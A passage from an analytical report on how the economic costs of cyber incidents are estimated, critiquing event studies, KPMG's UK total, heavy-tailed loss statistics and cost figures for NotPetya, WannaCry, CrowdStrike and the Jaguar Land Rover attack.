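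Recent work is just as divided. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 incidents that American companies had reported to the stock market regulator as important to investors. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07% over seven days. That figure is not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and the sample excludes incidents that companies considered minor.

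Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, used news headlines from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, with a median loss of $123 million per incident. The overall result was highly significant under the usual test, but not after the researchers corrected for two problems: shares of similar firms tend to move together, so the incidents provide less independent evidence than the test assumes, and prices swing more than usual around such news. Data breaches and the health sector still stood out, with average falls of 1.3% and 5.2% respectively. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, similarly found larger falls at firms from which the public expects more privacy.

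Gurjar and colleagues studied 44 ransomware attacks and found that share prices fell at manufacturers but changed little at technology companies, some of whose shares rose. The attacks may still have cost those technology companies money. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an event study measures the cost that investors expect, not the actual cost. Event studies also miss every firm without listed shares and every unannounced breach.

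In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) avoid the problem of investors' expectations by looking at company accounts. They matched the victims of 338 attacks on listed American companies with similar companies in the same industries, and followed both groups for a year. Two quarters after an attack, the victims' overheads were about 7% higher than expected from the comparison. For a company that spends $500 million a quarter on overheads, that is about $35 million in one quarter, far more than the typical loss in the public record.

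The accounts also suggest that share prices may give mixed results because an average across data breaches and ransomware attacks can hide the effects of each. Data breaches led companies to borrow and invest, without a lasting fall in operating income. Ransomware reduced earnings, mostly two to four quarters later, without a similar increase in borrowing.

The 7% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. The victims were somewhat larger than the companies they were matched with, although the researchers adjusted for this. Some of the extra spending probably paid for new security systems, which are a defence cost and may be useful for years. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that published losses capture most of what large companies spend after an attack.

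### One breach, four answers

Consider a listed company worth $5 billion. Criminals copy 100,000 customer records and lock the company's computers, which stops work for three days. The table gives the costs to the company and shows which of them each method would count. (All the amounts are invented.)

| Cost to the company | Interviews | Public records | Insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repairs | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
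| Notifying customers | $0.5 million | not published | $0.5 million |
| Court settlement | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Profit lost during the stoppage | $2 million | not published | $2 million |
| Profit lost when customers leave | $3 million | not published | not insured |
| Total | $8 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

In the interview, the managers report the full $8 million, but $3 million of it is their guess about customers who might have left anyway. The public record contains only the repair bill in the annual report and the settlement in the court papers. If the company had published neither, the incident would be in the database without a loss figure. The insurer's file shows $5 million, and the insurer pays $4 million if the company has to bear the first $1 million.

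An event study would be unlikely to detect a loss of $8 million, which is 0.16% of the company's value. If the company's shares randomly move by about 2% a day, a typical three-day swing is about 3.5%, or $173 million, so the study might show a loss or gain of $50 million for reasons unrelated to the breach. Researchers would need about 1,800 similar breaches to distinguish an average fall of 0.16% from chance. A larger fall could also be justified, if investors expect further lawsuits or conclude that the company is badly run.

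The four methods would give different costs even if they counted the same items, because they draw on different firms. IBM's size limits would include this breach but exclude a breach of 1,000 records or a million. The public record overrepresents incidents that lead to lawsuits. Of the other two sources, one covers only insured firms and the other only listed firms.

Insurance claims from firms of similar size, plus an allowance for lost customers, are probably a firm's best guide to what a breach would cost it. Public records are more useful for rare, very large losses, because those are hard to hide.

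### What other people pay

None of these methods measures the full cost to society. Suppose each of the 100,000 customers in the example spends three hours changing passwords and checking accounts, which is worth $7.5 million at $25 an hour. If 1,000 of them also lose $1,000 each that no bank refunds, and suppliers lose $3.5 million while the company is closed, outsiders bear $12 million in total.

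Adding this to the company's $8 million would overstate the cost to society, because the $1 million settlement is a transfer to customers. The $3 million of lost profit is also a transfer if the customers who leave go to equally good competitors. In that case, the cost to society is $16 million, twice the company's loss.

A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing a breach like this. Under the assumptions of the Gordon–Loeb model, which its co-author Lawrence Gordon presented at a hearing of the FTC (2018), a firm should always spend less than 37% (1/e) of its expected loss on security. If the breach has a 10% chance of happening in a year, the company's expected loss is $800,000, and it should spend less than about $294,000. Counting everyone's losses would double that limit to $589,000.

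Breaches often cost firms only a small share of their revenue. CISA looked at 12 of the best-known large incidents and found that eight cost the company about 0.5% of a year's revenue or less. By comparison, shoplifting, theft by staff and similar losses cost American retailers between 1.4% and 1.9% of sales. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concludes from Romanosky's results that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. But a firm that plans only for the median loss could go bankrupt, because the worst 5% of losses in Cyentia's data for 2024 were larger than the victim's annual revenue.

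Romanosky (2019) argues in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* that, contrary to the common view, frequent breaches don't prove that companies spend too little on security. Preventing every breach would cost more than it saved, and consumers could also do more to protect themselves. A customer who uses the same password everywhere, for example, makes any theft of passwords worse. But customers can't repair a company's servers, and before a breach they can seldom tell which companies have neglected theirs.

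Fines and lawsuits shift some of the cost of a breach back to the company. ASIS reports that the average cost of an American breach in IBM's study rose by 11% to $11.5 million, partly because of higher fines. Gurjar and colleagues point out that ransomware has a similar effect, because the company bears losses from its own weak security through a ransom or a stoppage. But many ransomware gangs now copy the data as well as locking it. Data theft featured in 40% of Allianz's large claims in the first half of 2025, up from 25% in 2024. The people whose records the gangs copy bear part of the cost of these thefts, even when the company recovers quickly.

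## From single incidents to a national total

Estimating what incidents cost a country requires knowing how many firms suffer one in a year and what the incidents cost on average. *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, combines the two for Britain. The UK government published the resulting estimate of £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP, while introducing a cyber security bill to Parliament. KPMG shows enough of its workings for anyone to redo the calculation.

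### Rebuilding the £14.7 billion

The number of victims comes from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, a government survey of about 2,000 businesses a year. In the 2024 survey, 50% of businesses reported a breach or attack. Only 13% of those businesses, or 6.5% of all businesses, reported a bad outcome such as stolen money, corrupted software or lost access to files. KPMG then removed the cases that cost £500 or less, which left 3.1% of businesses. It multiplied the share for each size of firm by the official number of businesses of that size.

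| Employees | Businesses | Share hit | Number hit | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 2,428,740 | 2.9% | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.73 billion |
| 10 to 49 | 241,165 | 4.3% | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.45 billion |
| 50 to 249 | 43,580 | 6.6% | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.62 billion |
| 250 or more | 11,285 | 10.9% | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.88 billion |
| All | 2,724,770 | 3.1% | 84,708 | £173,341 | £14.68 billion |

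Firms with fewer than ten employees account for 73% of the total, and large employers for only 6%. The estimate is therefore mostly a claim about very small businesses. In the cost data, the smallest firms have a turnover of up to £650,000, so a loss of £152,766 is almost a quarter of a year's sales or more. If that is right, about one small firm in 35 suffers such a loss every year, and one would expect cyber attacks to be a notorious cause of business failure. (The comparison is rough, because the survey sorts firms by employees and the cost data sort them by turnover. Some firms with nine employees sell far more than £650,000 a year.)

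The average costs come from Cyentia's 2022 study of publicised incidents, in which 74% of the organisations were American. Cyentia gives one set of averages by industry and another by size of firm, but none for the two combined. To fill the gap, KPMG estimated how many American firms of each size were hit in each industry. It multiplied these numbers by the industry averages, which gave an intermediate total of £7.9 billion for the United States. It then scaled the averages for each size of firm so that they produced the same total.

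The scaling multiplied Cyentia's average for each size of firm by 2.36. For firms with a turnover between £650,000 and £6.5 million, the average rose from £100,466 to £236,832. Without this step, the British total would be £6.2 billion. The averages by industry and by size probably disagree because incidents make the news more often at large firms, which pulls up the industry averages, while 71% of the victims in the American calculation are in the smallest group. Averages by size allow for this, so £6.2 billion seems more faithful to Cyentia's data.

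The assumption that British firms lose as much as American ones is also doubtful. KPMG defends it by arguing that both economies consist mainly of services, use similar software and face the same attackers. But the two countries' laws differ, and in IBM's study the average American breach costs more than twice the worldwide average, partly because of fines.

Other choices make the total too low. The calculation counts each victim once, even if attackers hit it several times in the year. The survey excludes sole traders and public bodies, and the costs leave out what firms spend on defence. The UK government published separate estimates for stolen intellectual property and for fraud that follows data breaches, which it puts at about £755 million a year. It warns readers not to add these to the £14.7 billion, because the methods differ.

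### An average that cannot be multiplied

All of Cyentia's averages are geometric means. KPMG keeps them because a few very costly attacks would push the arithmetic mean above the cost of most attacks. They are therefore suitable for describing a typical attack, but not for calculating a national total.

Totals built from geometric means also depend on how the incidents are grouped, whereas arithmetic means give the correct total with any grouping. For the ten invented incidents in the opening section, multiplying the geometric mean by ten gives $39,810, while the true total is $10.1 million. If the largest incident is separated from the other nine, applying the same method to each group and adding the results gives $10.0 million.

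To see how much this could matter, one can use the 95th percentiles that the model's source data include. In finance, the geometric mean is £309,181, and one incident in 20 costs more than £62 million. Suppose that losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form the familiar bell curve. Two points are then enough to fix the whole curve:

σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ geometric mean) ÷ 1.645

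arithmetic mean = geometric mean × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ measures how widely the logarithms spread, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. For finance, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 200, so σ is 3.22. The arithmetic mean is therefore about £56 million, 180 times the geometric mean.

| Industry | Geometric mean | 95th percentile | Implied arithmetic mean | Ratio of the means |
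|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | £98,343 | £4 million | £1.2 million | 13 |
| Construction | £46,695 | £4 million | £1.8 million | 39 |
| Finance | £309,181 | £62 million | £56 million | 180 |
| Transportation | £261,070 | £125 million | £297 million | 1,140 |

These figures show how sensitive the total is to the choice of average, but they are not estimates of what incidents cost. On the finance curve, the most expensive 1% of incidents account for about four-fifths of the mean, and the two points provide no evidence on whether such incidents exist. Halving the 95th percentile from £62 million to £31 million would cut the mean from £56 million to £16 million.

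Recorded losses suggest that the lognormal curve overstates the mean. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 4,667 losses from Advisen, the commercial database that Cyentia also uses. The paper's fitted curve has a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times as large. The actual losses have a mean of about $10.8 million, calculated by weighting the paper's figures for each type of incident. The curve therefore overstates the mean by roughly half, but the actual mean is still about 100 times the curve's median.

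The British table shows the problem too. It lists 1,229 large firms as losing a total of £0.88 billion. If the 95th percentile for finance applied to all large firms, the worst-hit 5% alone (about 61 firms) would lose at least £3.8 billion.

### Costs from one set of incidents, numbers from another

The British total of £14.7 billion can't simply be multiplied by the finance ratio of 180, because that gives an absurd £2.6 trillion, about 90% of GDP. The result is so high mainly because the original total already contains an error that inflates it. The costs describe incidents that became public, while the number of victims comes from a survey in which most incidents were small.

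Among firms in the survey that suffered a bad outcome, the median cost of the most disruptive attack was £500, and £970 at large firms. The two filters are consistent with this low median, since 6.5% of businesses had a bad outcome but only 3.1% had one that cost more than £500. KPMG's calculation therefore assigns a cost of £500 or less to about half of these incidents and an average of more than £150,000 to the rest, which is a very unlikely jump in costs.

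The survey probably understates costs. Many firms don't track them, and the person who answers is often not the one who pays the bills. A sample can also easily miss the most expensive incidents. If 3.1% of 2,000 firms were victims, the sample would contain 62 victims, with about a one in four chance of including any of the costliest 0.5% of incidents. But missing those incidents affects the arithmetic mean much more than the typical cost. A typical cost of £150,000 would be right only if ordinary victims had understated their own losses by a factor of a hundred or more.

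The best British evidence for the higher costs comes from the Department for Education, which runs an insurance-like scheme for state schools. According to KPMG, the scheme's confidential data are in line with the model's average of £98,343 for education. This gives the higher costs some support, but schools probably claim only for serious incidents, and most schools are larger than a business with fewer than ten employees.

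The American calculation avoids the mismatch because it takes both the costs and the number of victims from publicised incidents. It counts 40,633 victims a year, less than half the 84,708 in the British calculation, although the American economy is seven or eight times the size of Britain's. Among the smallest firms, about 0.2% are victims each year, compared with 2.9% in the British survey. KPMG calls the American frequency a lower bound and warns against comparing the £7.9 billion with its British total, since many victims never become public. The warning is fair, but the unpublicised incidents are presumably much cheaper. The British figure is so much larger relative to the economy because it counts these incidents without lowering the average cost.

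| Calculation for Britain | Total per year |
|---|---|
| KPMG's total multiplied by the finance ratio of 180 | £2.6 trillion |
| KPMG's total as published | £14.7 billion |
| Cyentia's averages by size of firm, without scaling | £6.2 billion |
| American frequency of publicised incidents, with the published average costs | £1.5 billion to £2 billion |
| £500 for each of the 84,708 victims | £42 million |

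The survey's filter guarantees only the amount in the last row, because every case it counts cost more than £500. KPMG describes its result as indicative and says that it may be too high, since the survey could overstate the number of serious attacks. This concern is valid, but the geometric mean makes the total too low, possibly by a larger factor. The £14.7 billion total may be close to the truth, but the method gives little reason to think so, since the two errors can't be expected to cancel.

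### How quickly large losses become rare

Using the arithmetic mean would not solve the problem either if a few enormous incidents determine that mean. In the losses that Shevchenko and colleagues studied, the largest 0.5% (roughly 23 of 4,667 incidents) added up to about as much as all the rest combined.

The tail index, which came up earlier in the discussion of surveys, measures this concentration. For large losses, a common approximation is:

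share of incidents that cost more than x = C ÷ x^k

where k is the tail index and C is a constant. If k is 2, losses above $10 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 million. If k is 1 they are ten times rarer, and if k is 0.5 they are only about three times rarer.

Losses ten times larger are 10^k times rarer, where k is the tail index, so each tenfold step up in size adds 10^(1−k) times as much to the mean as the step below. When k is 1.24, each step adds about 58% as much as the one before, and the sum settles at a finite value. When k is 1, every step adds the same amount, and when k is 0.5, each step adds about three times as much as the one before. In both cases the sum grows without limit, which is why the theoretical mean is infinite when k is 1 or less.

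The most common way to estimate k, the Hill estimator, uses only the losses above some threshold:

1 ÷ k = average of ln(loss ÷ threshold)

Suppose that four losses exceed a threshold of $10 million: $15 million, $20 million, $30 million and $200 million. The logarithms average 1.30, so k is 0.77 and the theoretical mean is infinite. Now suppose that the largest figure was a court award, and that the parties later settled for $40 million. The average falls to 0.90, k rises to 1.12, and the mean becomes finite. (Nobody would rely on four losses, but larger samples have the same weakness, because the extreme losses that decide the answer are always few.)

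### The dispute over the tail index

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, applied the Hill estimator to Advisen's data. Only 3,792 of the 132,126 events had both a known loss and complete information about the company. The estimates varied with the threshold, but for most industries and types of incident they were typically below 0.5. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, which could make them uninsurable. In a 2022 study of the same database, they repeated that the mean might be infinite for some companies and types of incident.

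These two results are not independent, since the same six researchers wrote both papers and used the same source. In a third paper, *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023), the six question how far such estimates can be trusted. They argue that the largest recorded losses are also the least reliable. Each one combines items such as lost income, legal fees, fines and damages, some of which are hard to measure. Courts may award billions that nobody ever pays in full. The people who record losses also seem to round the largest sums more. The paper lists the largest loss in each of 24 industry groups. Six of these losses are $1 billion or more, and five of those six are whole numbers of billions.

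The choice of method matters as much as the data. Some of the lowest estimates in the 2023 paper come from fitting the formula to every loss in an industry. For finance, where the smallest loss is $10, this gives a tail index of 0.107. If that were right, about 14% of financial incidents would cost more than $1 billion, or over 140 of the 1,027 in the sample, but the largest cost $460 million. Such an estimate mostly reflects the wide variation among small and medium losses, and is a poor guide to how quickly the largest ones become rare. Very low values of the tail index are therefore weak evidence for an infinite mean.

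Peters and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable records with a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses and corrects for their absence. They reasoned that if a few bad records were the cause, the estimates would stabilize, perhaps above 1, once those records were removed. Instead, the estimates kept changing with the number of losses removed. Bad records may well be part of the explanation, but this test did not show that they are all of it. Removing large losses is also risky because some of them are real, and those matter most for the total.

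Evidence for a finite mean comes from France. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural and suburban areas. The force recorded 208,037 cybercrime complaints between July 2015 and April 2019, of which 60,985 stated a financial loss. The median loss was €522, the mean €3,477 and the maximum €8.07 million. The researchers checked the 1,100 largest losses by hand and found few errors, most of them caused by a missing decimal point that had turned cents into euros.

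The researchers fitted one curve to ordinary losses and another to losses above about €10,000, using an algorithm to choose the boundary. The tail index was 1.24, with a 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26. This implies a finite mean, which they describe as a necessary condition for insuring a risk.

The narrow range overstates the certainty of the result because it leaves out the uncertainty about which method to use. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting curves, gave a tail index of 1.02 on the same losses, with a range that extends below 1. The Hill estimator gave 1.04, with a much wider range. The researchers prefer their own figure because the other two curves predict too many losses at the very top. But further down, their own curve puts the loss that one complaint in 200 exceeds at 13 times the mean, whereas in the data it is 25 times. Four other methods gave values between 1.15 and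 1.61, which favours a finite mean, but not by a wide margin.

The French and American results could also both be right, since they describe different victims. Fraud makes up 87.5% of the French complaints with losses of €500 or more, and the researchers believe that most complainants are individuals. A fraudster can seldom take more than a person has saved or can borrow. A company can lose its income for weeks and then face claims from millions of customers, so company losses probably have the heavier tail. The French data are therefore weak evidence that the mean company loss is finite, and the American data are too unreliable to show that it is infinite.

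### An infinite mean in a finite economy

The average of any list of actual losses is finite. The formula can give an infinite mean because it sets no upper limit on losses, but a real loss cannot exceed the total value of what there is to lose. The true mean is therefore finite, though if k is low, it depends almost entirely on where that limit lies.

The table shows this for incidents that follow the formula exactly and cost at least $1,000 each. Any loss that would exceed the limit counts as equal to it.

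| Tail index | Mean with a limit of $1 billion | Mean with a limit of $100 billion | Mean with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | $5,015 | $5,117 | $5,167 |
| 1 | $14,816 | $19,421 | infinite |
| 0.5 | $2 million | $20 million | infinite |

Raising the assumed cost of the worst possible incident from $1 billion to $100 billion barely changes the mean cost per incident with the French tail index, but multiplies it by ten with an index of 0.5. Data on thousands of ordinary incidents would provide almost no information about that maximum cost.

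A low tail index also makes past averages poor predictors of future losses. At an index of 0.5, and below the limit, total losses grow roughly with the square of the number of incidents. Ten years of incidents would then typically cost about 100 times as much as one year, because a longer period is likely to include a far larger loss. A rising average in such data could result from a longer observation period alone, without any change in crime or security. Averages can remain unreliable even when the mean is finite. At an index of 1.24, halving the typical error in an average takes about 36 times as many incidents, compared with four times as many for data with finite variance.

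If losses had an infinite mean, insurers could not offer unlimited cover at any premium, but they could still offer limited cover. According to Dacorogna and colleagues, earthquake losses have a tail index between 0.9 and 1.1, and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) deal with indices of 1 or less by limiting what they will pay. The same solution works for cyber attacks, but the victim bears any loss above the limit, and that loss is still part of the national cost.

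Limiting insurance cover doesn't remove the uncertainty about its price. Peters and colleagues calculated the most that a cautious company worth $1 billion should pay for cover limited to 10% of its wealth. The premium ranged from affordable to prohibitive, depending on the method and on how many extreme losses they removed. If insurers can't agree on a price for a single company with a fixed limit, an estimate for a whole country with no limit deserves much less confidence.

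A better national total would treat ordinary and extreme incidents separately. For ordinary incidents, the number of victims and the arithmetic mean cost should come from the same survey. Researchers could list the largest incidents, which are hard to hide, and add up the actual losses without fitting a curve. The losses that Shevchenko and colleagues studied add up to about $50 billion for 2008 to 2020, or just under $4 billion a year, most of it American. That total is far from complete, because 96% of the events in the database have no recorded loss. Some of the largest sums may also include awards that nobody paid. But as with complaint counts, an error in one record changes the total only by the amount of the error.

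## The largest incidents and whether losses are bounded

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber incidents since 1998 that each hit many victims at once and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Their individual costs add up to about $356 billion, which is less than the $635.8 billion in economic losses that *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) attributes to natural disasters in 2024 alone.

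The largest figures on the list are among the least reliable. Four email worms from 2000 to 2004 (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and ILOVEYOU) account for about 61% of the total. For three of them, Johansmeyer relied on the security firm Mi2g, which gave no method for its estimates and which other experts accused of spreading fear. Events since 2008 account for only about $40 billion. Johansmeyer concludes that catastrophes have become less severe as security has matured. That may be true, but inflated estimates for the early worms would produce the same pattern.

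### NotPetya and WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself, reached 150 countries in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Johansmeyer puts its cost at $4 billion, using an estimate by the cyber risk modeling firm Cyence. Two months after the attack, Reuters (2017) put the cost at $8 billion, and Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* gives the same figure.

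NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update channel of Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from the local subsidiaries of multinational companies to their worldwide networks. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying them could not restore the data.

Most accounts put the cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. Wired's list of the worst losses, reproduced by Zinio, attributes this total to the White House. But in its public statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018), the White House said only "billions of dollars in damage", and nobody seems to have published a calculation. Johansmeyer finds the $10 billion credible partly because three estimates are close together. One of them is $8 billion, a figure Johansmeyer gave off the cuff at an insurance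 workshop. The three average $9.3 billion, which implies that the other two are both $10 billion. Johansmeyer set aside as an outlier a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from RAND researchers.

In 2019 Clayton estimated that NotPetya and WannaCry together cost perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. Clayton also warned that early loss figures can be far too high, citing the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose reported losses were later revised from $255 million to $84 million.

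Clayton's range still looks too low. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists eight publicly traded companies that reported a total of $1.8 billion in NotPetya losses. The drug maker Merck alone reported $670 million. Wired lists another $384 million for the French construction company Saint-Gobain, which is not among the eight.

In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer traced $4.9 billion of the $10 billion to particular victims. The $4.9 billion includes $1.7 billion of insurance claims for Merck and $1 billion for FedEx, although FedEx itself reported $400 million. Using the two companies' own figures instead lowers the total to about $3.3 billion. Johansmeyer assumes that companies that published no figure lost very little. If that is right, at least half of the $10 billion has no known victim.

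Ukraine, the target, accounts for up to $560 million of the tally, or 0.5% of its GDP. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces this estimate to a remark by the finance minister, who called it the "boldest assumption". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET found 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that meant 80% of a $10 billion total, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its GDP, so the percentage probably refers to infected computers.

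### What the victims' customers lost

The missing billions may be losses at companies that NotPetya never infected. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers of the eight companies, and compared their profits with those of similar firms that had other suppliers. For example, they would compare a medical equipment maker that shipped through Maersk, a victim, to one that used a different shipping line.

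Crosignani and colleagues matched the customers with other firms by country, industry and size, and followed both groups from 2014 to 2018. Relative to the other firms, the customers' annual profits fell after the attack by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the median firm's profit. The researchers estimated the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported. The customers drew on cash and bank credit, and maintained investment and employment.

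Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the victim's industry had no fall in profits.

The $7.3 billion estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in profits of about 0.1% to 2.5% of assets, or a total loss of $0.7 billion to $14 billion. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* gives a figure twice the central estimate for the same study, perhaps from an earlier version. Comparing affected with unaffected firms may also overstate the loss to society, because some of the unaffected firms were competitors that could pick up the affected customers' lost sales. Those gains offset part of the damage but widen the gap between the two groups.

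Direct losses of about $3 billion plus $7.3 billion for customers would total roughly $10 billion. The usual figure is therefore plausible for victims and their customers combined, but probably too high for the victims alone.

### Two incidents of 2024

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth, handles payments and insurance claims for American hospitals and pharmacies. Ransomware shut down its systems in February 2024. Johansmeyer uses a cost of $1.6 billion, the top of the range UnitedHealth forecast that April. UnitedHealth later reported about $3.1 billion for the year. Both figures cover only UnitedHealth's costs and leave out costs to hospitals and pharmacies that had to borrow or cut spending while they waited to be paid.

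In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024). Johansmeyer, following Cyence, puts the loss at $1.7 billion. Parametrix, another firm that models cyber risk, put it at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Parametrix's chief executive estimated about $15 billion worldwide, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*.

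Johansmeyer rejected the $5.4 billion estimate because it was much higher than what insurers expected to pay. That gap is weak evidence that the estimate is too high, since many companies have no cyber insurance and policies often exclude the first hours of an outage. The outage belongs in the record even though nobody attacked CrowdStrike's customers, because a malicious update sent through the same channel could have reached the same machines and done more lasting damage.

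### Jaguar Land Rover: output lost or postponed

On 1 September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades British cyber incidents by severity, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly reports that the attack also affected more than 5,000 other organisations. The estimate covers lost business at the carmaker and its suppliers, emergency response and the rebuilding of computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. ITPro notes that the estimate excludes any ransom.

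More than half of the £1.9 billion cost, at least £950 million, falls on Jaguar Land Rover itself, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain's most expensive cyber attack*. (RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* wrongly assigns all of it to the company.) During the shutdown, analysts estimated the company's losses at £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Repair costs and the slow restart may explain why the company's share of the £1.9 billion is so much higher. Part of the £1.9 billion was a forecast, because the Centre published it in October 2025 and did not expect a full recovery until January.

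The official statistics give a smaller loss. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in January 2026 that falling car production had reduced September's GDP by 0.17%, according to the Office for National Statistics. That is roughly £420 million of Britain's monthly output of about £245 billion. That figure covers one month and one industry, while the Centre also counted suppliers in other industries and the months that followed. When a carmaker pays consultants to rebuild its computers, GDP also counts their work as output, while the Centre counts the bill as a cost.

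Neither figure separates output that Britain lost for good from output that it postponed. The British plants normally build about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so they would build about 25,000 in five weeks of weekdays. If the plants then built 10% more than usual, they would need 250 working days to catch up. If buyers waited for their cars, the remaining cost would be the delay and the overtime. The company would lose the sale when a buyer chose another make, and Britain would lose the output too if that car was imported.

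The plants could make up the lost cars only by producing more than normal in later months. The gap was 25,000 cars and the plants had limited capacity, so much of the loss was probably permanent. Short delays are easier to make up. NotPetya struck three days before the end of a quarter and pushed €35 million of sales at the skincare company Beiersdorf into the next one. The study of customers of firms hit by NotPetya used annual profits, so such delays largely cancel out and can't explain the $7.3 billion.

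### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The costliest incident of 2026 so far seems to have been an accident. Microsoft's email and other core products failed for 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, according to *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service outage* (McGreevy, 2026). *خدمات حيوية تعطلت في 74 دولة* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026) reports that the failure disrupted services in 74 countries and that Microsoft blamed a technical fault.

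Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated the damage from the global Microsoft outage at more than $7 billion, according to Life.ru's *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (2026), which cites the German newspaper Bild. That is almost three times the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. The consultancy also put American losses from all of November's outages at more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The cost to Microsoft itself may be nearly $500 million (Ehsan, *We Let the World Down*, 2026).

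The $7 billion estimate appeared within two days of the outage, too soon to know how much of the lost work people would make up later. Much office work that depends on email can be done a day late, so the figure may be too high.

For deliberate attacks in 2026, even the number of victims can be unclear. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) describes an April breach of Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings confirm about 18,400.

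### Four senses of "bounded"

A claim that cyber losses are bounded can refer to a single victim, a single event, a whole year or the chance of recovery.

Each victim's losses are limited, because a company can't lose more than it has. The eight companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied each lost at most 1.6% of their assets. But any damage beyond what a victim can pay falls on its creditors, customers or government. For example, Britain guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, and taxpayers would have had to cover any default.

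The maximum loss from a single event depends on how many victims one failure can reach and how long their systems stay down. The insurance scholars Eling, Elvedi and Falco suggest that an event becomes significant for an economy when it costs between 0.2% and 2% of GDP. Only SoBig and MyDoom passed the lower threshold, at just over 0.3%, and only if their entire worldwide cost is counted against US GDP. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about 0.06% of British GDP.

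The limit per year could be much higher, because a country can suffer several bad events in quick succession. In Johansmeyer's figures, the costliest event of 2003 caused $73 billion of damage, but five events that year together caused $132 billion.

*Recoverability* is whether victims can get back what they lost. A company can restore its files from backups, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again or revive a patient who died during a hospital outage. An incident's financial cost therefore doesn't determine whether its harm is permanent.

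### Why single events may have a limit

Companies use different software and network layouts, so few attacks work against all of them. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya because its systems were not fully integrated.

Staff can also fall back on manual work. Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, but its volume fell by only 20% because employees handled the rest by hand. Its terminals in New York and New Jersey used paper documents.

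Repairs after a cyberattack usually take weeks, not years. NotPetya stopped work at many of its victims for three or four weeks, about as long as the halt at Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer contrasts this with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of separate places to repair, some of them hard to reach. Software can be repaired faster because one working copy of a program can replace thousands of damaged ones.

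Most attackers also need a working economy. A ransomware gang earns nothing from victims who have no money, and a government that attacks other countries risks hurting its own companies. NotPetya infected the Russian oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and Johansmeyer guesses that it cost Russia about $245 million. But Russia released the program despite this risk, which is a reason to doubt that self-interest limits losses. Even when attackers intend limited damage, their software can spread further than they planned.

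### How the limit could fail

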